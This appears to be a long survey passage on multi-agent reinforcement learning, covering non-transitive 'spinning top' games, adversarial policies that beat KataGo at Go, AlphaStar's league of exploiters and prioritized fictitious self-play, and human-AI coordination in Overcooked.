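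Czarnecki and colleagues computed clusters for nine games, including tic-tac-toe, Connect Four, and Go on 3 × 3 and 4 × 4 boards. For eight of them, they sampled about 1,000 players per game, using search programs of different depths, some of them set up to lose. For StarCraft II, they used agents from an existing AI project. In all nine games, the clusters were largest at middling strength. In Blotto, a game invented by theorists in which players divide troops among several battlefields, the clusters instead kept growing as strength increased, because the best players must randomise over more and more arrangements. Kuhn poker, also invented by theorists, showed a similar pattern.

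The Go result is weak evidence about the full game, since a 4 × 4 board has 16 points and a full board has 361. Even on the 3 × 3 board, the strongest cluster contained more than one strategy. The narrow bottom is partly a result of including players who try to lose.

### Why larger populations stop cycling

The size of the clusters suggests how many opponents a learner needs. In the five-move game, a learner that keeps one opponent and always replaces it with the weakest strategy that beats it goes from rock to paper to scissors and back, and never finds the master move. If it keeps all three, the only strategy that beats them all is the master move. Czarnecki and colleagues prove more generally that if a population contains a complete cluster, any strategy that beats every member must come from a stronger cluster.

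"Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops" tested whether larger populations avoid cycling, using payoff tables and fictitious play that remembers only a limited number of strategies. Training started with the weakest strategies. At each step, the weakest strategy that beat the population on average replaced the oldest member. Choosing the weakest made the test harder and kept strong strategies from entering by luck. Small populations cycled in every real game. Larger ones reached a higher level before cycling, and above a critical size, training reached the strongest strategies in almost all cases. No population size helped in an artificial game made entirely of cycles, while a population of one was enough in an artificial game without cycles.

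The critical population size is hard to know in advance, because finding the largest group of cycling strategies requires searching the whole game. A learner that starts out strong needs a smaller population, because it begins above the widest part of the spinning top. Czarnecki and colleagues suggest this is why methods that start from human games or use look-ahead search can succeed with simple self-play.

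### Games between people

In *Measuring the Non-Transitivity in Chess*, Sanjaya, Wang and Yang (2021) looked for the spinning top in human games. They collected over a billion games from Lichess and FICS, sampled 120,000 from each month and sorted the players into narrow rating bands. They treated each band as one strategy and averaged its results against each other band over games with both colours. The largest clusters and the most three-way cycles appeared at ratings of roughly 1300 to 1700 in every year they examined. Limited-memory fictitious play on these tables reached the strongest bands when the population had at least 50 members.

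Sanjaya and colleagues suggest that cycles may explain why many players get stuck at these ratings, since they must learn to handle many different styles. But each rating band combines thousands of players with different styles, so a cycle among bands is not a cycle among individual players. The researchers also used Elo's prediction, which can't produce cycles, for pairs of bands with no recorded games. Such pairs should be most common at very high and very low ratings, where there are few players, so some of the narrowing there may come from the method.

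Bertrand and colleagues compared individual players instead, using 4.7 million Lichess games in which one player was rated at least 2400 and the other at least 2200. They split the results into parts that are either fully transitive or fully cyclic and examined the largest part. Among pairs of players who had met more than 80 times, that part was fully transitive. StarCraft II results were less transitive, even among pairs with more than 200 games. This supports the view that there is little cycling among strong human chess players, though smaller cycles could remain in the parts the researchers left out.

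### A weak player that beats KataGo

Human players and ordinary programs try to play well, so their games may never reveal a weakness that only odd play can exploit. Wang and colleagues searched for such weaknesses in KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program. KataGo learns by self-play and searches ahead before each move, with a search budget measured in "visits", roughly the number of positions it examines.

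Wang and colleagues trained an adversary against a frozen copy of KataGo, making it in effect an approximate best response to that one opponent. The adversary learned only from its own moves. When searching ahead, it predicted KataGo's replies by querying KataGo's network, without access to the network's internals. Training began against early versions of KataGo that did not search and moved on to stronger versions as the adversary's win rate rose.

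Training the first adversary took only 0.13 per cent as much computing as training KataGo. The adversary won 99.9 per cent of its games against KataGo playing without search. It did so by getting KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead on points. Wang and colleagues then stopped KataGo from passing unless passing was safe, and the adversary lost all 1,000 games.

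"Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs" describes a second adversary, trained against a patched version of the Go program KataGo with 14 per cent of the computing used to train KataGo. The adversary gets KataGo to build a large ring of stones, then surrounds and captures it. KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning typically stays above 99 per cent for most of the game and often collapses only one move before the capture. At 4,096 visits per move, where KataGo is much stronger than the best human players, the adversary won 97 per cent of games against the unpatched program. At 10 million visits, which would take over an hour per move on a good home computer, it still won 72 per cent of 50 games.

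If a win counts 1 and a loss −1, KataGo at 4,096 visits has an exploitability of at least about 0.95, out of a maximum of 1. But the adversary that exploits it loses to amateurs, whom KataGo beats easily. If the amateur always beats the adversary, the equilibrium of the metagame among KataGo, the adversary and the amateur gives each about a third of the weight, so Nash clustering puts the amateur in the same cluster as KataGo.

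Wang and colleagues present this result as a challenge to the idea that Go becomes more transitive as skill increases. It shows that a program far stronger than any human can still belong to a cycle with weak players. But perfect play can't be part of a cycle, and KataGo may be a long way from it, so cycling could still decrease among strategies stronger than any that now exist.

People can use the attack too. One of the researchers, a strong Go player, learned it from the adversary's games and won more than 90 per cent of games against a top-ranked KataGo program on a public server. The same player won even after giving the program a nine-stone head start, which would let a professional beat almost anyone. Other players have used the method against several other leading programs.

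### Attempts to make Go programs robust

In December 2022, KataGo's developer began starting 0.08 per cent of its training games from positions that contained such rings. The original adversary soon stopped winning, but more training restored much of its success. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, attacked later versions of KataGo and tried two other defences. Nearly all of the attacks in the table use a variation on the ring:

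| Program under attack | Adversary | Visits per move | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022 | Original | 4,096 | 97% |
| KataGo, May 2023, trained on ring positions | Original with more training | 4,096 | 47% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Further training | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | New "gift" attack, without a ring | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Further training | 65,536 | 56% |
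| KataGo after nine rounds of attack and defence | Adversary from the last round | 65,536 | 42% |
| KataGo after nine rounds of attack and defence | Separately trained adversary | 512 | 81% |
| New program with a different type of network | Original with more training | 65,536 | 78% |

In the gift attack, KataGo needlessly gives up two stones and then finds that the rule against repeating a position stops it from recapturing.

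Over the nine rounds, Tseng and colleagues alternated between training KataGo against the latest adversary and training the adversary against the improved KataGo. The final version beat all the adversaries from earlier rounds, so training did not cycle. Each new adversary found another variation on the ring. People find these variations no harder to defend against than the original, but what KataGo learned from one did not carry over to the next.

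The defence did make attacks harder. The separately trained adversary used less than 5 per cent of the computing that had gone into the defended program, but its win rate fell from 81 to 4 per cent when the program searched with 4,096 visits instead of 512. Over the nine rounds, training the adversaries also took 18 times as much computing as training KataGo to resist them.

KataGo's developer had suggested that the weakness might come from its type of network, which builds up its view of the board from small neighbourhoods. Tseng and colleagues tested this by training a program with a vision transformer, a network that can relate distant parts of the board directly. It reached the level of top human players but lost to the same kind of attack. They now suspect that self-play is the cause, because an opponent with the same weakness never exploits it. They suggest trying policy-space response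 oracles, which might discover such attacks during training. The designers of the StarCraft II program AlphaStar had already trained agents to find its weaknesses.

KataGo remains well ahead of people in ordinary play. In July 2026 it played three games in Seoul against Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player. Shin started each game with a two-stone advantage and lost the first (羊城晚报, *第三次围棋“人机大战”开打*, 2026), but won the other two (강성전, *'알파고 충격 10년' AI 넘어선 '신'의 한수…신진서, 카타고에 역전승*, 2026). A month later Ke Jie, who had lost all three games of a 2017 match against AlphaGo, said in a livestream that deliberately confused play could beat the best programs even after giving them nine stones (凤凰网, *围棋八冠王柯洁分享必赢AI方式*, 2026). The researcher had given KataGo the same head start.

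## StarCraft II: a league of agents and exploiters

In StarCraft II, a good player looks for what the opponent is doing and builds whatever beats it. A program that trains only against itself may never face some of these counter-strategies, much as KataGo never faced the attack that beat it at Go. DeepMind therefore trained its StarCraft II program, AlphaStar, in a "league" that included agents trained only to find weaknesses in the others. In 2019 AlphaStar reached the highest tier of human players.

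In StarCraft II, two players compete in real time. Each controls one of three races (Terran, Protoss or Zerg), gathers resources, builds an army and tries to destroy all of the opponent's buildings. Players see only the areas near their own units, so they have to scout. At each step AlphaStar has about 10²⁶ possible choices, and a ten-minute game takes thousands of actions.

### Why self-play chases cycles

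Three Protoss units give a simplified example of how armies counter each other. Immortals beat Stalkers but can't shoot aircraft, so they lose to Void Rays, which fly. Stalkers can shoot aircraft and beat Void Rays. An agent that builds Stalkers and plays against copies of itself will learn to build Immortals, then Void Rays, then Stalkers again. DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019) compares this to rock-paper-scissors and calls the underlying problem forgetting, because the agent keeps improving against its latest version while losing the ability to beat older ones.

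Some strategies are also easier to learn than others. An agent that controls ground units well will do worse at first if it builds aircraft, because it controls them badly. So it builds fewer of them, gets less practice and never finds out how good they could be. Fictitious play, which trains against all past versions equally, prevents some of the forgetting, but DeepMind found it did not produce strong agents in StarCraft II.

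### Who plays whom in the league

The league had 12 agents in training at once, as Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues (2019) describe in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*. From time to time each agent added a frozen copy of itself to the league, which never changed afterwards and served as an opponent. The agents fell into three types:

| | Main agents | Main exploiters | League exploiters |
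|---|---|---|---|
| **Number** | 3, one per race | 3, one per race | 6, two per race |
| **Opponents** | 35% current main agents, 50% all frozen copies, 15% old main agents they can no longer beat and past main exploiters | Current main agents, or their older copies if the exploiter wins too rarely | All frozen copies |
| **When they add a copy** | Every 2 billion steps | After beating all three main agents in over 70% of games, or after 4 billion steps | After beating every frozen copy in over 70% of games, or after 2 billion steps |
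| **Reset to the starting network** | Never | After every copy | 25% chance after each copy |

A main exploiter learns an approximate best response to the current main agents, like the adversary that Wang and colleagues later trained against KataGo. It can be useful even if it loses to every other opponent. A frozen copy of it joins the league, and the main agents have to learn to beat that copy. Resetting the exploiter encourages it to find a different weakness. If a main exploiter wins less than 20 per cent of its games, it plays half its games against older copies of the main agents, because an opponent that always wins is hard to learn from.

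League exploiters look for strategies that no frozen copy can beat. Main exploiters do not target them, so a league exploiter's strategy may have obvious weaknesses. DeepMind compares the exploiters to friends who help a player practice by exposing the player's flaws and don't need to beat everyone themselves.

Like policy-space response oracles (PSRO), the league trains approximate best responses to a growing population. But it assigns each type of agent its own kind of opponent, while PSRO usually draws opponents from a single meta-strategy for each player. The league also trains all its agents at the same time. It ran for 44 days, with 32 of Google's AI chips per agent, and produced almost 900 players.

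### Prioritized fictitious self-play

Playing equally often against every frozen copy wastes many games on opponents that an agent already beats. AlphaStar's agents instead used prioritized fictitious self-play (PFSP), which chooses opponents according to how difficult they are. Agent *A* meets frozen opponent *B* with probability

*f*(P[*A* beats *B*]) / Σ_C *f*(P[*A* beats *C*]),

where the sum covers all the candidate opponents *C*. The standard weighting function is

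*f*_hard(*x*) = (1 − *x*)ᵖ,

where *p* is a positive number that sets how strongly the agent concentrates on its hardest opponents. Main exploiters facing older copies, and main agents that are struggling, use *f*_var(*x*) = *x*(1 − *x*), which favours opponents of similar strength. Here are the resulting shares for an agent with three possible opponents:

| Opponent | Agent's win rate | Equal weights | *f*_hard, *p* = 1 | *f*_hard, *p* = 2 | *f*_var |
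|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 90% | 33% | 7% | 1% | 18% |
| Even | 50% | 33% | 36% | 28% | 50% |
| Hard | 20% | 33% | 57% | 71% | 32% |

With *p* = 1, for example, the three values of *f* are 0.1, 0.5 and 0.8, which add up to 1.4, so the hard opponent gets 0.8/1.4, or 57 per cent, of the games.

The weighting matters most when a new exploiter joins a large league. Suppose an agent wins 90 per cent of its games against each of 99 opponents but always loses to one exploiter. With equal weights, the exploiter appears in 1 per cent of games, so losing to it barely lowers the agent's average. With *f*_hard, the exploiter appears in 9 per cent of games when *p* is 1 and in 50 per cent when *p* is 2. Vinyals and colleagues describe this as a shift from maximising the average result towards maximising the worst-case result, as in minimax play.

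Unlike fictitious play, PFSP is not guaranteed to approach an equilibrium in two-player zero-sum games. In a league that contains rock, paper and scissors, with a draw counted as half a win and *p* set to 2, a learner that always plays rock meets paper in 80 per cent of its games and rock in the other 20, so its best response is scissors. Once it always plays scissors, it mostly meets rock and switches to paper, where it mostly meets scissors and switches back to rock. Only a learner that reaches an even mixture has no reason to change, because it then meets all three moves equally often.

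### How human games keep the strategies varied

Every agent in the league began as a network that imitated people. Vinyals and colleagues trained it to predict players' actions in 971,000 recorded games by the top 22 per cent of players, then refined it on 16,000 games that very strong players had won. They also summarised the strategy in each game, including the first 20 units and buildings the player made. The network took this summary as an input, so it could learn many different openings and play a particular one on request.

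During reinforcement learning, the agents received a penalty whenever their action probabilities moved away from those of the imitation network. In some games, the main agents also received extra rewards for following a strategy summary drawn at random from the human games. An agent that had become better with ground units than with aircraft therefore kept practising with aircraft.

To measure the effect, Vinyals and colleagues trained versions of the agent with some of these elements removed. The tests used one map, Protoss against Protoss, and a shorter training period. The resulting Elo ratings set a program that never acts to 0:

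| Use of human games | Elo rating |
|---|---|
| None | 149 |
| Imitation only, no reinforcement learning | 936 |
| Reinforcement learning starting from the imitation network | 1,020 |
| Same, with a penalty for moving away from it | 1,400 |
| Same, with rewards for following human strategies | 1,540 |

Without human games, the agent was weaker than the game's built-in "very easy" opponent, which was rated 418. Starting reinforcement learning from the imitation network raised the rating by 871 points, the largest gain, but the resulting agent was only 84 points better than imitation alone. Keeping the agents close to human strategies during training added another 520 points. This prepared AlphaStar for what people are likely to do, but it may have limited the search for weaknesses. The exploiters started from the same imitation network, so they were less likely to discover attacks as unlike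 human play as the one that beat KataGo.

### What the exploiters added

Vinyals and colleagues used the same simplified setting to test the rest of the league. The ratings in this table are for the main agents:

| League | Elo rating | Relative population performance |
|---|---|---|
| Main agents only | 1,540 | 6% |
| Main agents and main exploiters | 1,693 | 35% |
| Main agents and both kinds of exploiter | 1,824 | 62% |

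Relative population performance is the expected result between two leagues when each plays its equilibrium mixture of players in the metagame between them. For example, counting a draw as half a win, a league with only rock and paper would score 33 per cent against a league with all three moves, while two leagues with all three would each score 50 per cent. A high score means that a league can exploit the other without being very exploitable in return. Adding exploiters raised the main agents' ratings by 284 points, but it improved relative population performance much more than one might expect from that gain, because the mixture could also include the exploiters.

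A separate comparison varied how the main agents chose their opponents, with no exploiters in the league. The last column gives the agent's win rate against whichever of its past versions it did worst against, averaged over training:

| Opponents | Elo rating | Lowest win rate against past versions |
|---|---|---|
| All past versions equally (fictitious self-play) | 1,143 | 69% |
| PFSP | 1,273 | 70% |
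| Latest version only (self-play) | 1,519 | 46% |
| Half PFSP, half self-play | 1,540 | 71% |

Self-play produced an agent almost as strong on average as the one from the best method, but it lost more than half of its games to some earlier version of itself. An Elo rating combines results against many opponents, so it does not show this weakness. Playing against past versions kept the agent from forgetting how to beat them but slowed learning, and mixing the two methods kept the advantages of both.

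Among the Protoss players in the full league, Vinyals and colleagues counted about 3,000,000 rock-paper-scissors cycles that included at least one exploiter, but only about 200 among main agents alone. Each player in a cycle had to beat the next in at least 70 per cent of games. Newer main agents consistently beat older ones, and the league's equilibrium gave most of its weight to recent players. This fits the spinning-top picture of strong players, though the league trained its main agents specifically to avoid cycling.

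The main agents also improved against 17 agents outside the league, each following a chosen human strategy, such as an early attack with flying units, while the main exploiters performed worse as training went on. Vinyals and colleagues took both trends as signs that the main agents were becoming more robust. The exploiters' decline is weaker evidence, because each one restarted from the imitation network and had at most 4 billion steps to catch up with an opponent that had been improving for weeks.

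### Matches against professionals and online players

An early version of AlphaStar beat two professionals, Dario "TLO" Wünsch and Grzegorz "MaNa" Komincz, 5–0 each in December 2018. DeepMind announced the results in January 2019 in an earlier article, also titled *AlphaStar* (2019). DeepMind drew the agents for these matches from the Nash distribution of a 14-day league, the equilibrium mixture of the league's metagame. It drew them without replacement, so a professional did not face the same agent twice in a match. This randomised over whole strategies, as PSRO does, and made it harder for a professional to apply what they had learned in one game to the next.

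The conditions favoured the program in other ways. Both matches used one map and only Protoss, although TLO normally played Zerg. AlphaStar could also see every visible part of the map at once, while people have to move a camera. A prototype that had to use the camera, and had trained for seven days, lost an exhibition game to MaNa.

The version that Vinyals and colleagues tested later in 2019 used the camera, could play all three races and could make at most 22 actions in any five seconds. It used one network per race instead of a mixture of players. It played on Battle.net, the game's official online system, against people who had agreed to take part in the experiment but did not know which opponent was AlphaStar:

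| Race | Rating | Games won in the final test |
|---|---|---|
| Protoss | 6,275 | 25 of 30 |
| Terran | 6,048 | 18 of 30 |
| Zerg | 5,835 | 18 of 30 |

All three ratings were at Grandmaster level, the top tier, and higher than those of 99.8 per cent of the roughly 90,000 active ranked players on the European server. The imitation network alone had been rated above 84 per cent of players.

These games measured how well AlphaStar did against the population of online players, most of whom had not prepared to face it. Vinyals and colleagues say that the games do not directly measure how exploitable it would be under repeated play. They had stopped an earlier round of testing after 50 games, when AlphaStar's account was identified, and used several accounts in the final round to prevent this. MaNa praised the final version but said that a professional could still spot some of its weaknesses.

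### Population-based training in the narrow sense

Researchers sometimes call any method that trains many agents together "population-based". In the narrow sense, population-based training is a way of choosing a learning program's settings, which *Population Based Training of Neural Networks* (2017) introduced. Several copies of the program train in parallel with different settings. From time to time, a weaker copy replaces its weights and settings with those of a stronger one, then changes the settings slightly at random. The paper calls the copying step "exploit", but the term is unrelated to exploiting an opponent.

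*Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning* (Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2018) used this method for Capture the Flag in the video game Quake III Arena. Two teams try to carry each other's flag back to their own base, and the team with more captures after five minutes wins. The population had 30 agents, which played with and against others of similar skill on randomly generated maps. When an agent was clearly weaker than another, it copied the stronger agent's network, learning settings and internal rewards, which are the points an agent gives itself for events such as picking up a flag. Each copied setting or reward then had a 5 per cent chance of going up or down by 20 per cent. This process found useful values for the internal rewards, which was important because agents rewarded only for winning learned nothing.

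Replacing low-rated agents with copies of stronger ones would remove most of AlphaStar's exploiters, because an exploiter that beats a main agent but loses to many others would have a low rating. The league keeps these specialists because it needs them as opponents. Its agents restart from the imitation network instead of copying each other. The league used for the professional matches was closer to population-based training, since new agents branched off from existing ones and their settings could change.

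Pairs of Capture the Flag agents beat pairs of people by an average of 16 flags a game. Jaderberg and colleagues also asked two professional game testers to look for weaknesses by playing the same pair of agents repeatedly. On one fixed map, the testers won consistently after six hours of practice. They mapped the agents' preferred routes and coordinated by voice to avoid those routes. When the map changed every game, they found no reliable strategy and won only 25 per cent of games.

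The agents reacted faster than people, but this explained only part of their advantage. In *Capture the Flag* (2019), Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues tested a version with a 267-millisecond delay, similar to human reaction times. Strong human players won 21 per cent of games against it, and the testers won 30 per cent.

### Smaller leagues, and training without one

Few groups have the hardware to repeat AlphaStar's training. According to *Minimax Exploiter* (Bairamian, Marcotte and colleagues, 2024), it used about 500,000 processors and 3,000 graphics processors for 44 days. A later StarCraft II system, TLeague, used a much smaller network and about 13,000 processors and 144 graphics processors for 57 days. Training exploiters is a bottleneck because weaknesses take longer to find as the main agent improves. Bairamian and colleagues sped this up by rewarding the exploiter for reaching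 positions that the main agent evaluates as bad for itself. Their exploiter learned faster than an ordinary one at tic-tac-toe and Connect Four, and they also used it in a league for the fighting game *For Honor*.

More recent projects have kept only parts of the league. The agents in *Superhuman Safe and Agile Racing through Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) race against their own past versions in 75 per cent of games, with about 55 such versions by the end of training. In the rest they race against one of 20 fixed opponents, some of which drive for the best lap time and ignore other racers. *Strategy Masking* (2025) describes a small league for the bluffing card game Coup that has main agents and main exploiters but no league exploiters. Each exploiter trains from scratch for 50,000 games.

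These simpler methods can produce strong agents that remain easy to exploit. *FootsiesGym* (McDonald, Tsang and Kerr, 2026) compared PFSP with three other methods on a simple fighting game. PFSP agents beat all the others head to head. But when McDonald and colleagues trained new agents to beat each finished one, the PFSP agents were not significantly less exploitable than agents from standard reinforcement learning. Another method, EMAgnet, also beat the standard agents head to head but was the most consistently exploited. All the agents became more reluctant to attack as they trained, so they often failed to beat an opponent that stood still.

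Full leagues have the same problem. *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that in the fighting game Street Fighter, exploiters still succeeded about 94 per cent of the time against a league-trained agent, although league training and PSRO made agents somewhat more robust than the single-player version they started from. In competitive Pokémon, *VGC-Bench* (2025) found that exploiters won nearly every game against each of its four strongest agents after 3 million training steps. One of these agents won some games against a player who had qualified for the world championships, but strong players learned to beat it over repeated games, which AlphaStar's anonymous matches did not test.

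In *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026) question whether strong play needs a league. Generals.io is a real-time strategy game in which players expand across a grid, hidden from each other, and try to capture the opponent's base. Their agent played only against the current version of itself, without human games, and learned only from wins and losses. Training took seven days on four GPUs. The agent came first in all ten weekly rankings over two months and beat the two strongest human players 189–67 and 32–18.

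Two features of the Generals.io agent may have done some of what a league does. A bonus for unpredictable moves kept it from settling too early on a narrow strategy, and the version that played people used a running average of the network's weights, which was consistently stronger than the latest weights. Generals.io is also much simpler than StarCraft II. Long matches against strong people are a harder test than single anonymous games, but they are no substitute for testing against a trained exploiter, as KataGo's case shows.

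The scoring method can also affect which training method looks best. *Alpha-Kitten* (2026) trained agents in a league for the card game Exploding Kittens and ranked them both by total games won and by number of opponents beaten. The two rankings had different winners. Some training methods produced agents that won heavily against weak opponents, while others produced agents that narrowly beat everyone.

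*StarSkirmish Bench v0.2* (McPheeters, 2026) gave each language model an hour to write a program that plays the original game, *StarCraft: Brood War*. The best model, GPT-6 Astra, won only 7 per cent of games against three of the strongest human-written programs. The number of practice games a model played against the seven strongest opponents available was the best predictor of its score. This resembles PFSP, which selects hard opponents more often, although better models may simply have chosen to practise that way.

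## Overcooked: best responses to a population of partners

In a fully cooperative game, the players share one score, so nobody gains by exploiting anyone else. An agent can still do badly if its partner has learned a different way of doing the job.

### Passing in a corridor

Suppose two people walk towards each other in a narrow corridor. If both step to their own right, or both to their own left, they pass. Otherwise they collide. "Both right" and "both left" are equally good equilibria, so either can serve as a convention. An agent trained by self-play will learn one of them at random. Two agents trained separately will collide about half the time, even though each always passes a copy of itself.

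Now suppose that 70 per cent of people step right:

| Strategy | Chance of passing a random person | Chance against the worst partner |
|---|---|---|
| Always right | 70% | 0% |
| Right 70% of the time, like the population | 58% | 30% |
| Toss a coin | 50% | 50% |
| Always left | 30% | 0% |

Most people step right, so always stepping right is the best response. Tossing a coin is the safe choice, and two people who both do it are in a third equilibrium, but they collide half the time. An agent that happened to learn to step left is also playing an equilibrium strategy, but it will collide with most people. It can learn that right is the better choice only from information about people.

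Two-player zero-sum games don't have this problem, because their equilibrium strategies are interchangeable. Suppose (*x*, *y*) and (*x*′, *y*′) are both equilibria of a game with value *v*. Strategy *x* earns at least *v* against every strategy, including *y*′, and *y*′ holds every strategy to at most *v*, including *x*. So *x* earns exactly *v* against *y*′, and neither player can gain by changing. In Kuhn poker, for example, all of the first player's equilibrium strategies do equally well against the second player's equilibrium strategy. In the corridor, by contrast, the players collide if one follows the "both right" equilibrium and the other follows "both left".

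A human's mistakes also have opposite effects in competitive and cooperative games. *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) illustrates this with two small examples. In the competitive one, the agent expects 3 points because it plans for the human's best reply, but gets 7 when the human replies badly. In the cooperative one, it aims for a joint result worth 8 points but gets 1 when the human makes the wrong move.

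### Training with a model of people

To study the problem, Carroll and colleagues built a simplified version of the video game *Overcooked*. Two chefs on a small grid put three onions in a pot, wait 20 time steps for the soup to cook, pour it into a dish and deliver it to earn the team 20 points. One of the five kitchens is so cramped that the chefs easily get in each other's way, and another separates them so that neither can make a soup alone. A third, Coordination Ring, is a loop where both chefs can walk clockwise or both anticlockwise, much like the corridor.

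The researchers trained some agents by self-play and others by population-based training, with three agents in each population. For a third kind of agent, they recorded about 16 games between people in each kitchen and used half of the games to train a network that imitates human moves. They then trained the agent to score as highly as possible with this network as its partner, so the agent is an approximate best response to a model of human play.

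Sixty people then each played with one kind of agent. The agent trained on the human model scored higher than both of the others in three kitchens and about as high as the better of them in the remaining two. Its overall lead over each was statistically significant after the researchers removed 41 games, including many in which people seemed to be testing the agent instead of cooking. With those games included, its lead over self-play fell just short of significance.

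The self-play agents' habits explain some of the difference. In Coordination Ring, they usually acted as if traffic went one way and kept bumping into their human partner until the partner gave way. In a kitchen with two pots, they used only one and waited beside it while their human partner filled the other. People learned to work around such habits during a game, which may be why the difference was smaller with people than with a simulated human.

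In the two kitchens where the human model was poor, the agent trained on it had little or no advantage. A program that planned its moves by looking ahead was even more sensitive to errors in the model. It did well when it knew exactly how its simulated partner would move, but got stuck in loops when it used a model built from other people's games. Best responses to poker programs were similarly fragile.

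### Fictitious Co-Play

Collecting human games is expensive, and Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021), in *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, replaced the human model with a population of artificial partners. Their method, Fictitious Co-Play, has three steps:

1. Train 32 agents separately by self-play, changing only the random numbers that set up their networks.
2. Keep three versions of each: the untrained network, the version that had reached half of its final score, and the finished agent.
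3. Freeze all 96 versions and train a new agent with partners drawn from them at random.

If *S*(*x*, *i*) is the team's average score when strategy *x* plays with partner *i*, the new agent maximises

(1/96) Σᵢ *S*(*x*, *i*).

This has the same form as population return in the rock-paper-scissors benchmark. The 32 separate runs provide different conventions, and the early versions stand in for unskilled players. Because the partners are frozen, the new agent has to adapt to them. If all the agents learned together, they would tend to settle on the same convention.

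Partners in the population don't need to follow each convention as often as people do. If half of the partners step left in the corridor and half step right, no fixed choice works more than half the time. But an agent that sees which way its partner is starting to move can match it, and the same skill works when 70 per cent step right.

Strouse and colleagues tested the method on the same five kitchens, with tomatoes in place of onions. The table shows the average number of soups delivered per game with partners the agents had not trained with:

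| Partner | Fictitious Co-Play | Without early versions | Without early versions, but with varied networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model of human play | 10.6 | 4.7 | 7.0 |
| Self-play agents of varied skill | 11.2 | 6.9 | 8.6 |
| Untrained agents | 8.6 | 1.0 | 3.2 |

Without the early versions of the partners, deliveries with the human model fell by more than half. Varying the size and memory of the partners' networks made up for only part of the loss, and did not help when the early versions were included. Training with more partners helped up to a point. With the human model, agents trained on 4, 32 and 128 partners delivered 8.4, 10.6 and 10.8 soups respectively.

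Next, 114 people each played 20 one-minute games with changing partners. Teams that included the Fictitious Co-Play agent delivered more soups than teams with agents trained by self-play, in a group of 32 agents that learned together, or with a model of human play. People also preferred it to each of the other agents, though only narrowly to the one trained with the human model. That model was built from only five games per kitchen, about a third as many as Carroll and colleagues had recorded, so the comparison doesn't show that training with artificial partners works better than training with a model built from plentiful human data.

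Fictitious Co-Play prepares an agent only for the kinds of partner that self-play produces, and those all try to maximise the score. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) describes a person who dislikes onions and is making tomato soup. The Fictitious Co-Play agent adds onions to the pot, making the soup worthless. Agents can also fail to do the jobs their partners leave undone. In *PopGen*'s (2026) tests, some partners plated and served soup but never fetched an onion. Self-play agents put no onions in the pot either, while an agent trained with a more varied population added about five per game.

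### What cross-play measures

Zero-shot coordination is the problem of working with a partner one has never met. Researchers usually measure it by cross-play, which pairs agents from separate runs of the same training method. Lanctot and colleagues paired agents this way in laser tag to measure joint policy correlation.

Gessler, Ellis and colleagues (2025), in *OvercookedV2*, doubt that the original kitchens test coordination at all. They trained ten agents by ordinary self-play and ten that began their practice games from situations that had come up when separately trained agents played together. The second group still practised only with copies of themselves:

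| Kitchen | Self-play: own copy | Self-play: other agents | Varied starts: own copy | Varied starts: other agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | 259 | 257 | 259 | 255 |
| Asymmetric Advantages | 278 | 278 | 277 | 276 |
| Coordination Ring | 214 | 96 | 269 | 198 |
| Forced Coordination | 199 | 138 | 200 | 193 |
| Counter Circuit | 163 | 59 | 184 | 140 |

Two of the kitchens had almost no gap. In the other three, training from varied starts removed 40 to 90 per cent of the gap, so much of it came from agents meeting situations they had not trained on. Carroll and colleagues had considered this explanation for their own results and thought it unlikely. But conventions probably still matter in Coordination Ring, where the largest gap remained, at 71 points.

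A high cross-play score is necessary for working with people, but not sufficient, because it only measures how well agents play with partners trained by the same method. If every run of a method learned "step left", its agents would always pass each other but would collide with 70 per cent of people.

### Many kitchens instead of many partners

Most researchers trained a separate agent for each kitchen. *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (Zhang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) reports that more than 700 papers have used Overcooked to study zero-shot coordination, and that almost all of them vary only the partners. Results on the five original kitchens can't show whether an agent has learned to cooperate or only learned the layout of one kitchen.

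In *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination*, Jha, Carvalho and colleagues (2025) tested this with a program that can generate about 10¹⁷ different kitchens. Agents trained by Fictitious Co-Play on one of the original kitchens scored 0 in each of 100 new ones. So did agents trained by E3T, a form of self-play that makes the partner's moves partly random and learns to predict them.

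Jha and colleagues instead trained a single agent by self-play across a huge number of generated kitchens, leaving out the original five. A habit such as "walk to the third square from the left" is useless when the room keeps changing, so the agent has to learn the task itself. In cross-play on the original kitchens, it did better than agents that had trained there, although it had not practised with varied partners.

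Eighty people then played with the agents in Coordination Ring or Counter Circuit. The many-kitchens agent outscored Fictitious Co-Play but not E3T, which had trained in the kitchen where it was tested. But people rated the many-kitchens agent the better partner, and it had the fewest collisions. Jha and colleagues suggest that it adapted to people even when they played inefficiently, which may have lowered its score.

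Varying the kitchen doesn't always remove the need for varied partners. Zhang and colleagues used a simpler task with two goals, where both agents must stand on the same one. As in the corridor, either choice works if both agents make it. When both the partner and the goal positions were new, agents trained by self-play across many positions earned about half as much as agents that had also trained with varied partners.

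The agent in that study was trained with a version of Fictitious Co-Play. The researchers trained six partners across many kitchens, kept early, middle and late versions of each, and trained a new agent with all of these versions, again across many kitchens. The new agent also had to predict what the kitchen would look like one step later, which requires guessing the partner's next move. It learned to tell skilled partners from unskilled ones. In one situation, it put its onion in the nearest pot if it had a skilled partner who would help fill it, and otherwise used the onion to finish a soup that needed only one more.

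In a study with 73 people, this agent scored higher than five others, including the many-kitchens agent and Fictitious Co-Play. The comparison did not include E3T, which had the highest score in the earlier study. Both studies tested people in the same two kitchens. The agents had not trained in them, but two kitchens are weak evidence of how well people and agents would work together in new ones.

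### Kitchens that require communication

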